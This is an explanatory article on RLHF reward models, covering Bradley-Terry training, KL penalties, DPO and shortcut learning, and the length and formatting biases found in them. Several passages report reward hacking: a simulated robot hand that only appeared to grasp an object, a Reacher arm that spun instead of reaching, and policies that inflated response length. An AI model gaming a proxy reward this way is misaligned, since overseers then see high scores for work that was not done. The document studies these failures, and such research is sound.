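# Shortcut learning in RLHF reward models, how reward models are evaluated, and why training them jointly with the policy is brittle

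## How a reward model is trained and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities, such as helpfulness or good prose, that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule. People compare the model's answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call the language model the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The standard method dates from 2017 and had become the main way to fine-tune the leading chatbots by the time *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed its weaknesses.

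### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the pipeline that later work took as standard. It used three steps to make GPT-3, an OpenAI model built to continue text, follow instructions instead. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine sampled responses from best to worst for each prompt in a set of 33,000. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and the researchers trained the reward model on those pairs. In the last step, the policy answered prompts from a set of 31,000 without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the policy towards higher-scoring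 answers. Contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

The reward model in this pipeline is a language model modified to return a single number for a prompt and a response. Ouyang and colleagues built it from the fine-tuned model by removing the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next word. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the largest policy, partly to save computation and partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

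The labels are noisy, with two contractors agreeing on the better response 72.6% of the time. The reward models' ranking accuracy (the share of comparisons in which a model scores the better response higher) was 72.4% on labels from contractors whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% on labels from other contractors. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which another language model, instead of people, picks the winner of each pair.

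To turn winners and losers into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that one item beats another. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B is then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average, over all labelled pairs, of

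loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 2.0 to the response a person preferred and 1.0 to the one they rejected. The model's predicted probability of that choice is σ(2.0 − 1.0) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person had chosen the other response, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Each training step raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude one minus the predicted probability, so it is almost three times as large in the second case. The loss does not depend on why the person chose a response, so a reward model can lower it by relying on any feature that tends to separate preferred responses from rejected ones, such as length or a confident tone.

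The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If the responses score 12.0 and 11.0 instead of 2.0 and 1.0, the probability is still 0.73 and the loss still 0.31. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone to all the scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 12 for one prompt and 2 for another therefore doesn't show which prompt got the better answer. The zero point is a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' written answers scored 0 on average. Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. Doubling 2.0 and 1.0 to 4.0 and 2.0 raises the probability to 0.88.

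### True reward, proxy reward and the KL penalty

Developers train a reward model because they can't directly measure the reward they care about. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this true reward as an unknown function that encodes the traits people want in a response. The reward model's score is a proxy reward, and RLHF trains the policy to increase it in the hope that the true reward will increase too.

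A reward model can score the worse option higher even when every labeller is honest. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values actions of type A at 1. The evaluator values actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks what is good about them in the other 60% and gives them 0. B's average value is 4, compared with 1 for A, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. Because the comparisons record only which action won, and not by how much, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them will score A about 0.4 higher than B.

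A policy trained on a proxy reward will find such gaps if exploiting them increases that reward. This is called reward hacking when the true reward stays the same or falls. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The people giving feedback watched 2D renderings of the scene, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The reward model had reproduced people's judgements well enough, but those judgements were based on how the grasp looked.

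Language models have a cruder version of the problem. Casper and colleagues note that models in reinforcement learning often drift into nonsensical text when nothing ties them to the model from which they started. The usual tie is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model at the start of reinforcement learning, the objective is to maximise

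E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL term is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The number β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues explain the penalty by where the reward model can be relied on: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the scores are accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers.

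This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(score/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, which the reference policy gives 90% and 10% of the time. If the second scores one point higher, the optimal policy gives it 23% of the time at β = 1 and 86% of the time at β = 0.25. These figures are the same if the extra point comes from an error in the reward model, so a higher β weakens the effect of correct and mistaken score differences alike. Adding a constant to both scores again leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies each product and Z(x) by the same factor.

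In practice, nobody can compute Z(x), because a language model has too many possible responses to sum over. Training instead approaches the optimum by trial. The policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable in small steps. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward and limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now widely used, doesn't need that network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Only the order and spacing of scores within the group then matter. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training models to act as agents, concludes that a reward model that reverses the order of two attempts risks reinforcing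 the worse one.

Developers can also alternate between training the reward model and training the policy. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can collect new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, use them to train a new reward model, and then train a new policy against it. Most of their own comparisons, however, came from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

### Two other ways to use preferences

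A reward model can improve answers without any change to the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. This takes more computation at the time of use, since each answer requires n attempts. Raising n has roughly the same effect as lowering β in training, because it gives the reward model more responses to choose from. If the policy produces the highest-scoring response 1% of the time, best-of-4 returns it in about 4% of cases and best-of-100 in about 63%. Whether this improves the answers depends on why that response scored so well. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists best-of-n sampling as a use of reward models alongside reinforcement learning and the filtering of training data.

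Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes the other way and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the formula for the optimal policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two responses. The resulting loss contains only the probabilities of the policy and the reference policy, and ordinary supervised training on the labelled pairs can minimise it. The quantity β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the policy's implicit reward. With β = 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser has implicit rewards of about +0.07 and −0.07, which give a preference probability of 0.53. DPO fits the same preference model to the same kind of data as an explicit reward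 model does, so it can also learn a misleading regularity in the pairs. It also learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Yang and colleagues point out that such a set may cover the policy's responses poorly once the policy has changed.

### Reward models that write, and rubrics

Everything so far assumes a reward model that returns a bare number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a judgement first. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the mechanism for a pair of responses A and B: the model generates a critique c and then a verdict l, and the probability of the two together factorises as

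P(c, l | x, A, B) = P(c | x, A, B) · P(l | x, A, B, c).

The critique can identify what matters for a given prompt, for example that a program's logic is more important than its comments. But training usually compares only the verdict with a label. The paper objects that developers expect sound reasoning to emerge from correct verdicts alone, when a critique with bad reasoning can still end in the right verdict.

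With rubric-based rewards, a language model judges a response on each of several stated criteria, and a fixed rule combines the results into one number. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a computer environment will react to an agent's actions, the judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the reward is the sum of the ratings, from 5 to 25. The criteria are easier to inspect than a scalar reward model's weights. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies the strong dependence of rubric-based rewards on the judge's quality as a drawback.

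### Where learned rewards remain in use

Some tasks need no learned reward because a program can check the output, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Reinforcement learning with such verifiable rewards has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning. In an August 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues find that automatic checks are unavailable for much of what people use language models for, including creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by agents. Learned reward models and language-model judges extend training to these tasks, but Yang and colleagues write that the scores "remain proxies for the intended objective". Even mathematical tasks may need more than a check against a known answer, since developers may want to reward a solution's style or length as well as its correctness.

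Technical reports on models released in 2026 describe different ways to divide scoring between rule-based checks and other methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following. For tasks without a checkable answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response, with a penalty meant to stop answers from growing ever longer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* combines rubric scores and rule-based checks in a nine-to-one ratio, with the small rule-based share intended to limit reward hacking. *AgentOmnia* routes each attempt at a task to rules, to a rubric or to both.

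Some developers still use scalar reward models, and others do not. *GLM-5* (2026) reports a mixture of rules, scalar models and generative models for tasks such as writing, role-play and translation. By its account, the scalar models give steady signals and train efficiently but are more prone to reward hacking, while the generative models resist it better but give more variable scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline without scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, its developers prepared training data with rubrics and used a generative reward model to judge the policy's answers. The policy itself serves as that reward model, so the same network writes and grades the answers, and reinforcement learning improves both abilities together. The developers say this design makes scoring robust with only a small set of human annotations.

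## What a shortcut in a reward model is

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the shape. It had learned to classify the pictures by location, whereas people would use shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on pictures with the original layout, because the moons were smaller.

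A shortcut differs from overfitting, in which a rule fits the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind. Ordinary held-out data expose overfitting but not shortcuts, which work on those data too. Geirhos and colleagues add that people decide which rule is intended. Nothing in the training pictures shows that shape should matter and location should not.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, apply the idea to reward models. They divide a response's features into those that affect its quality, which alone determine the true reward, and spurious ones, such as verbosity or an agreeable tone, that only correlate with quality. A reward model has taken a shortcut if its ranking accuracy is much lower on pairs where the spurious features no longer correlate with the preferred response but the data are otherwise similar.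 The definition sets no threshold for "much lower". It identifies a shortcut by its effect on accuracy, whereas two other definitions are based on the feature itself.

### The counterfactual and the statistical definition

The counterfactual definition compares a response y with an edited version y′ that differs in one feature, such as length, but is equally good, so that R(x, y′) = R(x, y), where R is the true reward. The reward model relies on a shortcut if r(x, y′) differs from r(x, y). Ye and colleagues state the corresponding ideal, that lengthening a response or changing its tone should not change its reward. The definition applies to a single response and can be used directly as an experimental procedure. The edit is hard to make because few rewrites change only one thing, and someone has to judge that the quality stayed the same.

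Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a statistical definition. They fix a list of measurable features φ₁, …, φ_K and a test distribution of prompts and responses. Feature φᵢ is spurious if

E[R | x, all features] = E[R | x, all features except φᵢ].

The equation means that once the prompt and the other features are known, φᵢ does not help predict the true reward. It does not involve the reward model, so Lamparth and colleagues also use linear reliance, which is the coefficient of φᵢ in the best linear approximation of the reward model's score over the same test distribution. A shortcut is a spurious feature with a non-zero coefficient.

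The definitions can disagree. Suppose that only correctness matters and that longer answers tend to be correct. The statistical definition classes length as spurious if the list of features contains both length and correctness, but as relevant if it contains length alone, because length then predicts the true reward. The counterfactual test classes length as spurious in both cases, because the edit changes the length and leaves correctness alone. Lamparth and colleagues treat the causal definition, in which a spurious feature has no direct effect on the true reward, as the basic one and the statistical definition as the part of it that data can reveal. The two coincide only under strong assumptions, including that no unmeasured factor influences both the features and the reward.

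The statistical version also requires that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. This fails for exclamation marks in very short responses, because the length limits how many there can be. Reliance also depends on the distribution of responses as well as on the reward model, so the same model can show none on one set of responses and a good deal on another.

### A worked example

Suppose that each pair has one correct and one wrong answer, that labellers always choose the correct one, and that the correct one is longer in 90% of training pairs. Correctness is hard to judge from the text, for example because the answers are long derivations, and the reward model's best estimate of it picks the correct answer in 70% of pairs. Assume that the errors in this estimate are independent of length. The ranking accuracy of three rules then depends on the test pairs as follows.

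| Rule | Longer answer correct in 90% | In 50% | In 10% | Equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Correctness reading only | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Best fit of both | 90% | 50% | 10% | 70% |

On test pairs like the training pairs, the length rule is 20 percentage points more accurate than the correctness rule. Its accuracy drops to chance when length no longer predicts the better answer, and it is wrong nine times out of ten when the correlation reverses.

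Bradley-Terry training can use both cues. The best-fitting scores add ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 points for being the longer answer and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points for looking correct. Using both lowers the average loss from 0.33 with length alone to 0.29. But when the cues conflict, length outweighs apparent correctness, so the model ranks any two answers of different lengths as it would by length alone. Ranking accuracy on those pairs is therefore the same for a reward model that has learned all it can about correctness as for one that has learned nothing about it.

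If the reading's accuracy rises to 95%, looking correct is worth 2.94 points, which outweighs length, and the best-fitting scores rank 95% of pairs correctly in every column of the table. There is then no shortcut under a definition based on a drop in accuracy. There is still one under the counterfactual definition, because the longer of two correct answers scores 2.20 points more just for being longer. This matters in training because the policy responds to differences in score, not only to which of two fixed answers scores higher.

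### Why more data of the same kind need not help

Length does predict the better answer in this data, so the 2.20 points aren't an estimation error, and more pairs from the same source would only make the estimate more precise. A different mix of pairs would change it. If the longer answer were correct in half of the training pairs, for example, the best weight on length would be ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about image data, where cows mostly stand on grass however many photographs one collects, and they report that even very large data sets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

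Training data can also make it impossible to distinguish two explanations of the preferences. Suppose the reward model can detect correctness perfectly, but in every training pair the correct answer is long and the wrong one is short. Let a response score w points for being correct and 1 − w points for being long. For every w between 0 and 1, the correct answer leads by exactly one point, so every w gives the same predictions and the same loss, and adding more pairs of this kind can't determine w. On a pair with a short correct answer and a long wrong one, however, the correct answer leads by 2w − 1, which can be anything from −1 to +1.

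Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) analyses how precisely unlimited data of different kinds would identify a reward function. For agents that act over many steps, comparisons determine the reward of every possible step if a labeller compares all possible pieces of behaviour and makes mistakes at the rates the Bradley-Terry formula gives. Without mistakes, the comparisons would reveal only which behaviour has the higher reward, but the mistake rates also show how much higher it is. A labeller who chooses A over B 95% of the time reveals a wider gap than one who chooses A 73% of the time.

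So using comparisons doesn't make shortcuts inevitable. The gap comes from cases the comparisons don't cover. Skalse and colleagues show that if labellers compare only complete runs from the usual starting points, the comparisons don't constrain the reward for steps that no run can reach. When someone then uses the learned reward where very different states are reachable, its values depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to choose some of the functions that fit the data over others. In the example above, short correct answers paired with long wrong ones correspond to those unreached steps.

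*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives experimental examples of ambiguous rewards. In some of its grid-world tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. In good runs the agent stops at the goal, so calm water is correlated with success, although stopping anywhere calms it. In a version with lava on the grid, policies trained with standard preference learning reached an average return of 8.7 across five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how often the learned reward model rewarded the spurious goal instead of the real one.

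### The first controlled experiments

Shortcuts are hard to prove in human preference data because the data doesn't include the true reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, avoided this problem by using simulated robot tasks whose true reward they knew. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. They added random actions to a skilled policy to get runs of varying quality, used the true reward to label the better run in each pair, and trained a small neural network on the labels. They tested the network on 1,770 pairs of new runs. Then they trained a policy on the learned reward and compared it with one trained on the true reward.

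| Task | Ranking accuracy (52,326 pairs) | Success, learned reward (780 pairs) | Success, learned reward (52,326 pairs) | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones (45.0 versus 3.4 in Reacher), so weak reinforcement learning doesn't explain the failures. Extra data made a large difference in Feeding and almost none in the other two tasks.

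In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. Joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training runs, so the learned reward put a small positive weight on it, and the policy spun the arm fast enough for that weight to dominate. Joint speed is a distractor, a feature with no influence on the labels. When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors from the reward model's input, the Reacher policy improved drastically, and performance fell almost linearly with the number they left in. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the error involved a feature that did matter. In most training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward favoured a smaller signed difference in position instead of a smaller distance. This rewarded the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

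In Itch Scratching, as in the worked example, the right feature was present but hard to read. The network had all the measurements it needed to work out whether a scratch had happened, yet neither more data nor a larger network produced a policy that could scratch. Adding an explicit input that recorded a successful scratch improved performance sharply.

Labelling errors made the policies much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller, including one who flipped 10% of labels at random. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5% that had learned from less data. They also measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one. For Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels on the kind of behaviour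 in the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it on the behaviour that arose during policy training (0.164 against 0.130).

Hiding information from the reward model had the largest effect. In another Feeding experiment, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model could no longer observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. A policy with the same restricted view still succeeded in 99.0% of attempts when it trained on the true reward.

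In these experiments, optimisation drove the policy towards states absent from the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores were too high. Penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution did not help, and neither did 50 rounds of retraining on comparisons that included the newest policy's runs. The experiments used small networks and synthetic labels, so their success rates don't carry over to language models. They still show that high ranking accuracy does not guarantee a sound reward.

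### Failures that resemble shortcuts

Labellers may prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. A reward model that favours length then predicts their choices correctly, and the fault lies in the labels, as it did with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object. To distinguish a shortcut from faulty labels, experimenters can show labellers two versions of an answer that differ only in length. If the labellers choose at random and the reward model favours the longer version, the reward model has a shortcut. If the labellers also favour the longer version, more labels from the same people won't remove the preference, even if the pairs are carefully balanced.

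Random labelling errors do not favour any particular feature. If 10% of the labels in the worked example flip at random, the longer answer wins 82% of training pairs instead of 90%, and the correctness reading agrees with 66% of labels instead of 70%, so length remains the stronger cue. Noise can still make the right feature harder to learn, as the robot experiments showed. Not all disagreement is noise, however. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses under a shared rubric. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 would mean full agreement, and interviews showed that they disagreed because they used incompatible clinical frameworks.

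A reward model that gives each option a single score can't represent some preferences. If a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce its choices, however much data the model is trained on. With a shortcut, a better reward function of the same form exists, but the training data didn't select it. Both problems can occur together. When the Feeding reward model's inputs didn't include observations of the food, no function of those inputs could match the true reward, and the model also put weight on a joint angle and two motor commands unrelated to feeding.

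A shortcut exists in a reward model before any policy trains on it, while reward hacking is something a policy does. A policy may not exploit a shortcut if it is only lightly trained, and with heavy training it may also exploit errors that no correlation in the data produced, such as arbitrary scores on nonsensical text. Researchers don't use the two terms consistently. Ye and colleagues, for example, use "reward hacking" for the reward model's own reliance on spurious features.

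In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the policy learns the wrong goal from it. Chen and colleagues cite the standard example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. Agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. Because the game rewarded only getting the coin, training on levels with the coin elsewhere could correct the policy. A reward model that had learned to reward running right would reinforce the mistake on those levels.

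### Hard cases

A longer answer may be better because it is more complete, but Lamparth and colleagues note that length is also tied to hedging and flattery. Because length can improve an answer directly, their definition counts it as relevant and doesn't flag a reward model that overvalues it, which they accept as the cautious choice. The counterfactual definition can do better if the feature is defined more narrowly. Adding a missing step to a proof changes both length and quality, while repeating the conclusion in other words changes only length, so a reward model that scores the repetition higher has a shortcut on padding. The size of the effect also matters. If a hundred useful words raise the true reward by 0.2 and the score by 0.5 on the same scale, only the extra 0.3 is unjustified.

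A confident tone can make an answer better or worse, depending on whether the answer is correct. Suppose that it adds 1 to the true reward of a correct answer and subtracts 1 from that of a wrong one, and that 80% of the confident answers in the training data are correct. The average effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. A reward model that adds 0.6 for confidence everywhere will look sensible on average, but it will raise the score of a wrong answer that becomes more assertive. Confidence does affect quality here, so it isn't a spurious feature, and the error is to reward it regardless of correctness. The Feeding reward had a similar flaw, since it kept favouring movement in one direction after the spoon had passed the mouth.

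Agreement with the user is harder still to separate from correctness. When a user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, the correct answer agrees with them if they are right and disagrees if they are wrong, so two answers to the same prompt can't be equally correct but differ in agreement. This breaks the statistical definition's requirement that features can vary separately, and Lamparth and colleagues note that in such cases the definition labels a feature spurious by default. A test has to edit the prompt instead, so that the same question comes once from a user who believes the right answer and once from a user who believes the wrong one. Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero point across prompts, so the test compares the correct answer's lead over the wrong one rather than its raw score. If the lead is 3 points when the user is right and 1 point when the user is wrong, correctness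 contributes 2 points and agreement adds or subtracts 1.

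## Which shortcuts reward models have been found to take

A reward model can favour a feature because labellers like it or because it accompanies better answers in the training pairs. The preference may also come from the base model, the language model that developers started from. Most studies test finished reward models, which shows the combined effect of these causes but not which one is responsible. For length, formatting and some preferences between words, researchers have also changed the training pairs or the base model to see how the reward model's preference changes.

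### Length

Policies tend to write longer answers after RLHF. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced this mainly to the reward model, though researchers had long attributed it to PPO. They used 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama and three preference data sets: WebGPT, which has human judgements of long answers to open questions; Stack, which has technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, in which a language model wrote both responses in each pair, under instructions designed to make one better than the other. PPO raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

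One study measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting responses into 20-token bins and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each bin. Gains within bins made up 2.0% of the total on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. The rest came from a shift to longer responses. Because the old and new responses hardly overlapped in length on WebGPT and Stack, the study repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty. The shares were then 15.1% on WebGPT, 19.1% on RLCD and 56.5% on Stack. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before PPO and had little room to get longer.

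Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|.

The reward is highest when response y has exactly L tokens, where L is a target between 120 and 250 that depends on the data set. Twelve simulated annotators, all language models, compared the resulting answers with those of the fine-tuned model before PPO. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won.

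| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of 8 samples, no PPO | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this measure, the learned reward was hardly better than counting tokens. The simulated annotators may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight samples gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered the policy towards more descriptive text and away from repetition. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

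The longer response was labelled as the preferred one in only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet across eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. It was highest for WebGPT, where the labels favoured length least. The reward models had trouble learning from most pairs, and the gap between the two responses' scores stayed near zero throughout training. When the models did rank a pair confidently, they usually put the longer response first, even when that was wrong. This resembles the worked example, in which correctness is hard to read from the text and length is easy.

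Balancing the training pairs by length helped in some cases. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until preferred responses were shorter as often as they were longer, by similar amounts. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell to −0.09 and ranking accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, so the model had learned something besides length. On WebGPT, the correlation fell to −0.13, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62. Balancing on length may leave correlated features, such as the amount of detail, unbalanced. The experiments also did not vary the base model.

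Several newer reward models penalise length, at least in mathematics. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Three are from Skywork, which used the same training pipeline on different base models: Llama with 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older model from 2023 built on DeBERTa, a small text-understanding network.

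For each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the researchers had a language model write a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words) and a longer version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias would prefer the short and long correct solutions to the wrong one equally often. The first two columns of figures below show how often each model preferred each correct solution to the wrong one. The other columns give correlations between length and reward, first across all responses in the benchmark RewardBench 2 and then among 64 responses to the same prompt, using prompts from GSM8K and from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions.

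| Reward model | Concise correct wins | Verbose correct wins | RewardBench 2, all prompts | AlpacaEval, same prompt | GSM8K, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

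DeBERTa shows the traditional bias toward longer answers. It is at chance on concise answers and does well only when the correct answer is also the longer one. The other four models lose between 7.5 and 25 percentage points of accuracy when the correct answer is padded. But on RewardBench 2 all five give higher rewards to longer responses, so the direction of the bias depends on how it is measured.

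The two results are compatible. The RewardBench 2 figures mix responses to different prompts, whose scores have no common zero, and longer responses there may be better. The GSM8K comparison keeps the final answer the same and adds unnecessary explanation. It supports only the conclusion that these four models give lower scores to padded solutions to easy maths problems, sometimes lower than to wrong ones. Some of the drop may be justified, because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the longer versions and could have added mistakes. Among responses to the same open-ended prompt, four of the five models still slightly favour longer ones. Their correlations between length and score are at most 0.17, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found with a similar measure, though on different prompts and responses.

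Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which the developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers, but they didn't test this explanation by retraining. The three Skywork models lose 7.5, 11.8 and 13.9 points, so the base model seems to affect the size of the penalty but not its direction.

### Formatting

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. For each feature, the researchers built 200 pairs by taking a response that had the feature and removing only that feature. This is the counterfactual test from the previous section. The table shows how often the version with the feature won, counting ties as half a win. If the feature has no effect on a reward model, that version should win half the time.

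| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic (generative) | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise-model (compares two responses) | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% | 84.75% | 47.75% |
| ArmoRM (scores several attributes) | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
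| FsfairX (Bradley-Terry) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX, debiased) | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr (implicit DPO reward) | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% | 58% | 21% |

Six of the seven models favour bold text, most of them almost every time. The models agree less on the other features. FsfairX, for instance, scores the version with emojis higher in only 15% of pairs. OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data meant to reduce several biases, though not formatting bias. Its preference for bold text is weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists is stronger.

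The preference is partly in the labels. Zhang and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses in existing data sets and found that both people and GPT-4 tended to choose longer answers with more bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and unlike people, it also favoured emojis and links. These counts can't show whether people like bold text or whether better answers happen to contain more of it. The way labels are collected may also matter, since the preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average was labelled as preferred. Zephyr, which was trained on that data, favours only exclamation marks and links.

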